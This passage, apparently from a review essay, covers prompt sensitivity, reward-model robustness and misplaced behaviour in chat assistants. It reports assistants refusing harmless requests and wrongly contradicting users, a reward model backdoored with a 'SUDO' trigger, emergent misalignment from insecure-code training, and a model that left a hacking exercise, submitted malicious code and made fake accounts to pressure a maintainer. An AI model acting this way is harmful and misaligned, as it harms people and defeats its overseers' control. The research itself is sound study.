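The ranking of models also became steadier. The table covers the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its middle columns show how well the rankings of the same four open models agreed across templates, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column is based on human grading of Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark.

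| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rigid marking | Ranking agreement, judge model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On a mathematics benchmark where the ordinary marking program already recognized equivalent expressions, it gave nearly the same stable results as a judge model, so stable results don't always require a judge.

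Sclar and colleagues' data support this challenge. They found the large gain from deleting colons when they scored answers by ranking the probabilities of the valid options. When they instead checked whether the reply began with the right answer, apparently with the same model, deleting the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. For the Falcon models, accuracy by this second method had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with how often the model named any valid option, right or wrong. The 76-point gap is therefore poor evidence that a model's knowledge depends on punctuation.

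But the last column of the table also shows that some sensitivity is real. Across all six benchmarks, the human markers gave all twelve replies the same mark for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these changes. Average accuracy can hide them because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Even the 73% may overstate the models' consistency, since two different wrong answers get the same mark.

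### The sensitivity that remains

Some answers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's denials of simple sums, are wrong under any method of marking. Failures on ordinary test questions are less absurd but fairly common. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when models saw six wordings of each multiple-choice question, 15–30% of questions got at least two different answers.

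A rewording can also change the meaning, in which case the answer should change. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked for this with unusual care. They note that software for measuring similarity may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. They had a model write ten versions of each of 200 medical exam questions. They kept a version only if at least two of three language-inference models classified it and the original as implying each other, and a clinician made the final decision. They kept 1,761 of the 2,000 versions.

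The researchers then tested 16 small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the question set, 7–17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15–37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were the most harmful changes, while expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice had little effect.

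These figures have three limitations. Alkaeed and colleagues marked answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, a method that Hua and colleagues criticize. They did keep the answer options and the cue "Answer:" fixed, so a mismatch in format should have affected every version about equally. They also compressed the models to save memory, which made some less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions in one set whose correctness changed was 20.2% with compression and 12.1% without. Finally, a low share can reflect low accuracy, because a model that gets few questions right has few right answers to lose. The model with the lowest share in the study, 15%, got only 29% of those questions right, while guessing would get 20%.

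*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion than its data support. It warns that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice, and gives an example in which reordering a sentence changed a diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. But in the main test, which used 100 questions and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, changing the sentence structure reduced the share of valid responses only from 98–99% to 93–95%.

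Stronger models seem to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray was normal, using four wordings of the question. They measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two versions of the test, GPT-5 scored 0.75 and 0.95 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 and 0.96. The weakest open model, Janus-Pro, scored 0.05 and 0.24. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

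A model's reply quality also tends to be more consistent on instructions it answers well. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored one model's replies to 12,000 instructions, each written in eleven versions. Instructions with higher average scores tended to have less variation between versions (R² = 0.70 for a linear fit). Some of this is arithmetic, because scores stop at 100 and an average near the top leaves little room to vary. Many of the versions also added irrelevant background, vague wording or typing errors, so the study partly tests how models cope with worse prompts.

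### How far apart are two prompts inside a model?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect with a standard approximation from calculus, the first-order Taylor expansion. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers by which a layer of the model represents two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be the correct next token. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, then

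log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g is the gradient, which gives the effect on the log-probability of a small change to each number in h₀. The size of the right-hand side can't exceed

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

the length of the gradient times the distance between the two representations. If this limit is close to zero, the two prompts must give the right answer almost the same probability.

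In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, so nothing keeps their outputs similar.

But a high limit allows a large difference without guaranteeing one. With made-up numbers, a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70 limit the change in log-probability to 3.5, which is enough to multiply a probability by 33. The change reaches that limit only if the new wording moves the representation exactly along the gradient, and someone who rephrases a question isn't looking for that direction. In 3,000 dimensions, a random move of the same length would typically change the log-probability by about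 0.05, or the probability by about 5%.

The approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier mixes two scales, because Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's representations to the same length before measuring distances but apparently didn't rescale the language model's. If a language model's representations get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if their directions don't change.

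The account has some experimental support. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit were also more sensitive on an existing measure. When Liu and Chu forced the two representations to match at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This drop was nearly guaranteed, since matching the representations removes much of the difference that later layers could act on. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

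Distinguishing such prompts also helps a model predict text, since text in capitals often continues in capitals and a formal letter continues formally. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-2-7B's internal state to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they examined. Sensitivity to format becomes a problem only when it affects the choice of answer.

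### Which combinations of words does the model use?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break an output into the contributions of words and groups of words. They hide some of the words in a question and record v, the log-odds of the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

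Suppose the model has to explain the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner. If the log-odds are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible, the interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, so most of the effect comes from the combination. Interactions in larger groups also come from adding and subtracting in this pattern.

In one example, a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch to a wrong option. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the test questions, about half of the important interactions changed sign when the answer changed, and most of them were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

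Qin and colleagues computed an overall sensitivity score for 50 open models and found four factors that lower it:

- Scale: within a family, larger models were less sensitive.
- Supervised fine-tuning: almost all instruction-tuned or chat models were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Dense architecture: models that use all their parameters for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A small change to a prompt may send the same question through different parts.
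- Few-shot examples: including solved examples in the prompt helped, and the first example usually helped most.

All four mainly steadied interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and changed little.

The method may explain part of that last finding. A two-word interaction combines four outputs, while an eight-word interaction combines 256. Small changes in all those outputs can add up even if the model treats long combinations the same way as short ones. The overall score has a maximum of 2, and the 50 models score between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the steadiest model is very unstable by this measure, though its answers may rarely change.

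*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance with Causal Tracing* (2026) reports that Rupprecht and colleagues also found larger models generally more consistent when answering World Values Survey questions, though all the models remained sensitive to paraphrasing and the order of the options. Scale doesn't guarantee consistency, since some of the largest gaps Sclar and colleagues found came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

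Few-shot examples help less consistently. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that examples made MedGemma, Google's open medical model, less accurate and increased its bias toward certain answer positions from 0.14 to 0.47 on the paper's measure. Examples can clarify a task but also give the model new patterns to copy.

### When the questions are about opinions

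People's answers depend on wording too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% preferred the programme when its description said that 400 people would die. Question order also matters. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first.

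*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested different wordings of a prompt that had a model annotate material for business research. Restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. The paper recommends that researchers pilot-test prompts as they do survey questions.

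The parallel with people works well for framing but less well for format. A frame or an earlier question gives people something to weigh or compare, and it tends to push many of them the same way, whereas Sclar and colleagues' formats did not push different models the same way. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) grants that people's answers shift with framing and question order, but argues that a model's answers shouldn't change drastically when the meaning of a question stays the same. If they do, it says, researchers can't treat those answers as a reliable picture of the model's values.

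A language model's answers to a political questionnaire can depend heavily on the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to the Political Compass, a 62-item test, in different languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.125 points between two languages. After the researchers paraphrased the test by machine-translating it into German and back, the difference almost vanished (−0.031). Other differences persisted, especially between French and English, and one between Spanish and English became clear in four of the five models only after the paraphrase.

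Models sometimes seem sensitive to wording because the rewording changed the question's meaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of a survey question that was incomplete without its answer options. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to rephrase the question without seeing the options, it misunderstood the question and wrote five versions that the options didn't fit. It kept the intended meaning in all five versions when it was given the options. A researcher who used the faulty versions might have mistaken the resulting changes in answers for unstable opinions.

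### Is the value unstable, or only the measurement?

Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.52, and a paraphrase lowers this to 0.48. If the researcher records only the more likely answer, the model appears to switch from "agree" to "disagree", though the probability has barely changed. A fall from 0.95 to 0.05 would be recorded the same way, so papers that count only changed answers can't distinguish small shifts from large ones.

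Even a large change in a model's answers has several possible explanations. The questionnaire may poorly measure a tendency that is stable in the model's other behaviour. The tendency may be real but depend on context. Or training may have produced no lasting tendency on that topic, so the model gives whatever answer the wording suggests. Only the last two explanations are relevant to whether trained values are fragile.

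*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) provides evidence for the first explanation. Its researchers instructed models to answer as people from particular groups, then measured how far the models' value profiles shifted. The average shifts were 0.67 and 0.71 on a normalized scale when measured with two standard questionnaires, but 0.37 when measured with the models' generation probabilities. The corresponding difference among real people was 0.20. The questionnaires therefore overstated how well the models played those roles.

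Better tests would ask each question in many wordings verified to have the same meaning, and report both the average probability of each answer and the spread. They would also include reversed statements, as a 2024 collection by Ceron and colleagues does. A model that agrees with both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should not rise" tends to agree with statements regardless of its view of taxes. Researchers would then need to check whether the answers predict what the model does when it gives advice or carries out a task. If its behavior changes with irrelevant wording as much as its answers do, the instability comes from the model rather than the test.

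### From variation to a feature

Most of these experiments show that the output varies but do not identify a feature that makes it vary. A paraphrase changes many things at once, including word choice, length, tone and the division into tokens. Liu and Chu measure the distance between two prompts' representations inside a model, but do not identify which property of the prompts separates them. Qin and colleagues name combinations of words, but these come from the question itself and are mostly ones a person would use too, such as "NOT", "lay" and "eggs".

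Designs that change one thing at a time come closer to identifying which features affect a model's answers. Sclar and colleagues compared 500 formats per task in LLaMA-2-7B and found that the choice of separator clearly shifted the distribution of accuracy in 22% of tasks, whatever the rest of the format. By the same standard, the use of capitals did not shift it in any task. In that 22% of tasks, the separator is a feature that affects the model's answers, at least under that scoring method.

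Sadanandan and Behzadan found that shuffling answer options changed MedGemma's prediction 59.1% of the time and cut accuracy by up to 27.4 points. Since the options themselves stayed the same, the model must have been responding to their positions.

Restrepo and colleagues identified a feature used by models that barely react to how a question is worded. When they paired each X-ray with the clinical text of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they instead replaced the X-ray and kept the original text, accuracy fell only to 82%. The model was relying on the text and hardly using the image, which rephrasing the question would not have revealed.

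People can easily see all three of these features, so they are alien only in the same weak sense as the brackets in Haiku's sums. The experiments also don't show why the models respond to position or separators. A preference for one position might have helped in training because the right answer was there more often, or it might be an accident that training never corrected. To tell which, one has to look at the training data, as Murray and colleagues did for Haiku's odd denials.

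## Do reward models and chat assistants respond to cues nobody meant to teach?

Developers try to give an assistant its values in post-training, but the assistant can also learn to respond to unintended cues there, in two ways. A reward model may learn to score answers partly by their layout or phrasing, and an assistant trained on its scores may then pick up the same preference. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may also happen to pair a behaviour with an incidental feature of the prompts. There is evidence of both, but researchers have traced the second much more convincingly.

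### How rewording can reverse a preference

The formula that turns two reward scores into a probability, σ(r(A) − r(B)), is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952.

In a made-up example, a reward model scores a careful answer 1.2 and a careless one 0.4. The careful answer leads by 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance that people prefer it. Someone then rewords both answers without changing their content, and the scores become 0.7 and 1.1. The careful answer now trails by 0.4, and its chance of being preferred drops to 40%. The ranking reversed even though neither score moved by more than 0.7.

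The formula doesn't require two wordings of the same answer to get similar scores. Training fits the scores to the wordings in the data, and any cue that helps with those may affect the score of a new wording. But a reversal can mean very little, because a lead of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of only 52%, and a shift of 0.2 is enough to reverse it.

### Boxes, comments and look-alike letters

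*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the best open reward models of late 2024 for such reversals. The researchers took items from RewardBench, a standard test in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models before and after five of these changes, compared with 50% for guessing.

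| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by another model | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" and "good" comments (Python code) | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

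The look-alike letters are one of the few changes to text that people can't see. A Cyrillic "е" looks like a Latin "e" but has a different code, and the model receives the code. Accuracy fell close to chance, as one would expect if the text had become hard for the model to read. People and the model receive different information here, as they do when differences in eyesight complicate the image experiments, so the result is poor evidence that the model has a strange idea of what makes an answer good.

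In the Python test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one. Comments don't affect what a program does. The models' accuracy fell well below chance, so they must often have relied on the comments, a misleading cue that people can easily recognize.

Answer format is the clearest case of an unintended cue. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box made with LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 23 points. It still ranked most pairs correctly, so the box was only one of the features it used. The swap didn't affect another model, InternLM2 20B. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to these formats, but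 they didn't trace the preference to particular training data.

Other effects are harder to explain. When the researchers appended strings such as "and true is true" to the prompts and answers, one 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71% to 83%, while most of the others got slightly worse. Such effects seem to be specific to individual models, as with the prompt formats that Sclar and colleagues tested.

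Wu and colleagues also tried to train the problem away. For each answer y to a prompt x, with a human rating s, they generated a paraphrase ỹ and minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. The second term penalizes the model for scoring the two wordings differently. On a set of difficult chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under all the changes shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Most of those changes were nothing like paraphrases. When each reward model chose the best of 64 replies from an assistant, a judge model tended to prefer the choices of the more robust one. It won up to 59% of the comparisons in these and related tests, so fixing the reward model also improved the assistant's answers.

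However, accuracy on the unaltered questions in that set fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Perhaps the ordinary reward model had been using cues in the wording that helped on familiar items, much as the fragile patterns in medical images helped on familiar tissue slides. But a penalty on differences between scores could also lower accuracy in other ways, such as by making the model less responsive to real differences in quality.

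### Looking for unstable features inside a reward model

A change in score doesn't show which internal feature caused it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zürich, tries to find the features responsible. It applies Ilyas and colleagues' idea of non-robust features to reward models, using the term "unstable features" for those that predict preferences but become unreliable when the wording changes.

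The researchers tested four reward models, mainly on pairs of answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They kept the pairs that a model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking. In the paraphrase test, they used gradients to find the five most influential tokens in each answer and had GPT-4o reword the text at those points. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking reversed. In the other test, they appended a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

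| Reward model | Ranked correctly before any change | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned model, 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

As the first column shows, Beaver did barely better than chance on the original pairs, so many of its correct rankings were probably luck, and it isn't surprising that a search could reverse them. On a second dataset, about common misconceptions, three of the models began with accuracies of 14–28%, worse than guessing. Reversal rates on that dataset reach 99.4%, but they are based on a small and unusual set of items.

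The added phrases also carry meaning. One is "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading." This gives a reader who can't check the answer some reason to trust it less, and a false warning makes a true answer worse, so people would be right to take the phrase into account. Still, the result shows that a reward model's score can depend on how an answer describes itself, which could teach an assistant to praise its own work.

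Even the paraphrases aren't entirely neutral. In one printed example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the better reply gently suggests other ways to calm down. The paraphrase of that reply opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", which some people would rate lower. The paper's definition requires human preferences to stay the same after the change, but the procedure relies on GPT-4o to follow an instruction to preserve the meaning.

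### What sparse autoencoders add

A layer of a reward model represents each token as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a single feature is usually spread over many of them. To separate the features, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Gorton and Lewis applied to an image classifier. The encoder turns the list h into a longer list z, here with 16,384 entries, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

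z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are parameters. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (the sum of the entries of z).

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy. The second penalizes every active entry, so most entries are zero for any given token. An active entry tends to represent something that recurs in the data, such as a topic or a tone of warning, though a person may not be able to name it.

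The researchers averaged these entries over each answer, took the difference between the two answers in a pair, and trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from altered ones whose ranking had reversed. On the harmlessness data, it classified the paraphrased pairs correctly 92–95% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 51–56% of the time when it used the layer's original numbers. The autoencoder works from those same numbers, so it only made the information easier to use.

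But a classifier could do well at this task by recognizing GPT-4o's style, without detecting anything about preferences. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the classifier's accuracy on one of the Skywork models fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. A good part of what it had learned seems to have been style, though not all. A stricter test would also include paraphrases that didn't change the ranking.

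The working definition of an unstable feature has a similar weakness. A feature counts as unstable if the average size of the difference between the two answers on that feature changes by more than some threshold after the rewording. The feature doesn't have to predict which answer people prefer. A feature that responds to warnings would qualify if someone added warnings to the answers, even if it had never helped the model during training. So meeting the definition shows that a feature is sensitive to rewording without showing that the model relies on it, which is the gap in step 1 of the argument about alien features.

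Suppressing the features is a better test of whether they cause the reversals. The researchers picked the 200 entries whose activity rose most in altered answers, set them almost to zero and counted how many reversed rankings were corrected. As a control, they did the same with 200 random entries. Both tests used the poisoned model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. The word reversed 92.5% of that model's correct rankings on the harmlessness data.

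| Entries suppressed | Paraphrases put right | Added phrases put right | "SUDO" put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 most raised by the change | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| 200 at random | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

For the planted trigger, the method clearly found the features that mattered. It had some success with the added phrases. For paraphrases, the chosen entries did no better than random ones, so there is no good evidence that they caused the reversals. Random suppression may work as often as it does because the paraphrasing stopped the moment the ranking reversed. Many of those pairs were probably near-ties that any disturbance could tip back. (It also tipped about 13% of the untouched pairs the wrong way.)

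A second method learned a correction to the reward model's score from all 16,384 entries, without changing the model itself. Across the four models, the correction fixed 81–100% of the rankings that added phrases had reversed, but only 21–65% of those that paraphrases had reversed. For one Skywork model, it still fixed 68.7% of rankings, down from 81.3%, when the added phrases were new and shared no vocabulary with the old ones, so it had learned more than a list of phrases.

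*Preference Instability in Reward Models* therefore identifies internal features best where people can already see the cue. Ordinary rewordings would be better evidence of something alien, but for these the paper shows only that rankings reverse, not which features cause the reversals.

### Searching an assistant for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues started from the training data. They call it "chunky post-training" when a model learns the accidental patterns in each separate chunk of that data along with the behaviour the chunk was meant to teach.

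To find examples, they built a search program called SURF. It needs a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". It then works in rounds:

1. The program draws up to five attributes for each new prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
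2. The model under test replies to each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 are meant for unmistakable failures.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the store holds three prompts. Two demand a yes-or-no answer and scored 90 and 80, and the third is about chemistry and scored 40. The yes-or-no attribute then has a weight of 170 and the chemistry attribute a weight of 40, so the next round will draw the yes-or-no attribute about four times as often.

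Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that triggered five inappropriate behaviours: writing unneeded code, coldly analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics where it didn't belong, contradicting a user who was right, and refusing a harmless request. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the share that led to a failure.

| Misplaced behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
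|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Cold analysis | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Haiku's 100% means that every prompt left at the end of the search drew an unjustified refusal, after the program had discarded prompts that didn't. A full search of 15 parallel runs with 20 rounds each produces about 108,000 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand triggered a failure, that many random prompts would include about 108 failures, more than enough to fill the 75 places available.

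Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, but a model may have a low figure only because the search went in the wrong direction. Opus 4.5 also judged the replies, at least for contradictions, and may have been lenient with its own. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The individual failures are easier to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into a Python program. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. A user with severe cancer, a small son and large debts asked Gemini 3 to assess treatment using a list of abstract principles, and it calmly set out which principles favored letting the user die.

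A good assistant should sometimes refuse, write code or solve riddles, but the models did these things in response to the wrong prompts. This matters for values because a model's compassion is less dependable than it appears in ordinary conversation if the model stops showing it when a request looks like an optimization problem.

### The failures survived rewording

A search like this might find only flukes that disappear when a word changes. To check, Murray and colleagues took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 ways without changing its substance, and sampled 100 replies to each version. The models failed in tens of percent of the replies, except in the mathematics searches, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly.

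This is the paper's most useful result for the argument about alien features because it shows that a model can depend on an unintended cue without being sensitive to small changes in its input. A developer who tested these prompts only by paraphrasing them would have found the models' responses fairly consistent, even though they were wrong.

Haiku kept denying simple sums through many rewordings, but stopped when the sum was in brackets. Its answers also depended on the numbers. It rejected most small sums but tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. People can state that rule, but nobody has explained it, and outsiders can't trace its origin without Anthropic's training data.

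### Tracing the cues to the training data

Murray and colleagues could trace the causes in Tülu 3, because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all of its training data. Their tracing program, TURF, begins with a language model that writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a failure, it proceeds as follows:

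1. One judge model describes the bad reply without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, who does know, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. The program finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It counts which groups the prompts behind those responses belong to.
4. The feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count becomes the suspected trigger.

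In one case, Tülu 3 answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 pointed to prompts with elaborate, formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. In another case, the model said that Ai2 had made other companies' chatbots. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples concern its own identity, but they were enough to teach it to answer "Ai2" when asked who made an AI model.

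A third cue, LaTeX formatting, made Tülu 3 worse at mathematics. One of its training datasets uses LaTeX in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In that dataset, 65% of responses use a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the result. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their content, the model used the package 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, although such training might be expected to remove it.

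Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers to logic questions laid out like the data-extraction tasks in its training set, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, hardly changed on the same questions. This suggests that the layout itself didn't make the questions harder.

TURF alone can only suggest possible causes. It counts how often a kind of prompt appears among the matches but doesn't correct for how common that kind is in the whole dataset, so a very common kind could rank first just because it is common. The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the data and trained new models.

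One part of Tülu 3's training data contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these corrections and different numbers of normal answers to questions that named the right inventor. Using fewer corrections or more normal answers reduced the denials of true facts, and all the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the push-back data lowered the denials further, so the corrections weren't their only source.

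They ran the same kind of test on a harmless quirk. Tülu 3 often ends solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93% of such problems in its training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

These experiments show that the model relies on a cue, which most of the prompt experiments couldn't show. The form of the question predicted the right response in training, so the model learned to use it, and changing the data changed the habit. Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. In Tülu 3, further stages of post-training strengthened some and weakened others, and the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had such habits.

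Context weakens these responses considerably. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation) greatly reduced the failures SURF could find in Claude models and made the remaining ones harder to reproduce. In Tülu 3, placing almost any other exchange before an invention question made a false denial less likely. Part of the cue may therefore be that the question appears alone, as it did in the training data. Conditional misalignment, in which misbehaviour appears only when a prompt resembles bad training data, similarly depends on context.

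### Are these cues alien?

People can recognize every cue traced in Tülu 3 once someone points it out, so formal vocabulary, LaTeX and questions about inventors are alien only in the same weak sense as the brackets. Murray and colleagues find this reassuring, because developers can in principle fix a failure if they can identify its cause.

But their method was unlikely to find cues that are hard to describe, because SURF builds prompts from attributes written in plain English and TURF looks for triggers among descriptions written by a language model. Both programs would miss a cue with no short description, such as a faint statistical pattern in word choice, or report it as something that tends to accompany it. The results therefore show that describable cues cause many odd failures, but not how many failures have causes that nobody can describe.

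### When a fact that should matter has too little effect

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing despite a fact that should stop it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case that AISI (2026) described, which caused no harm, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

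*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Yet it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. A test that changed only irrelevant details of the prompt could miss this failure, because a model may attack just as readily however the prompt is worded.

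So the model could apply the concept of harming a real person when asked about it, but the concept had too little influence on what the model did. It behaved badly even though the relevant feature was familiar, whereas under step 3 of the argument, odd values should follow from odd features.

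## Does surface form predict how narrowly trained misbehaviour spreads?

Step 3 of the argument moves from the features a model uses to what it favours. Researchers can test that step by training a model to misbehave in one known way and seeing where else it misbehaves. They have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

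The experiments suggest that surface form has a large effect on where the misbehaviour appears, but doesn't produce it on its own. If the misbehaviour appears wherever a prompt looks like the training data, a model's conduct may depend on details that people would rightly ignore. People have a better chance of predicting the misbehaviour if it depends on a concept such as "malicious person".

### Insecure code and eight questions

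Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every reply in the training data was code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. On new requests of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

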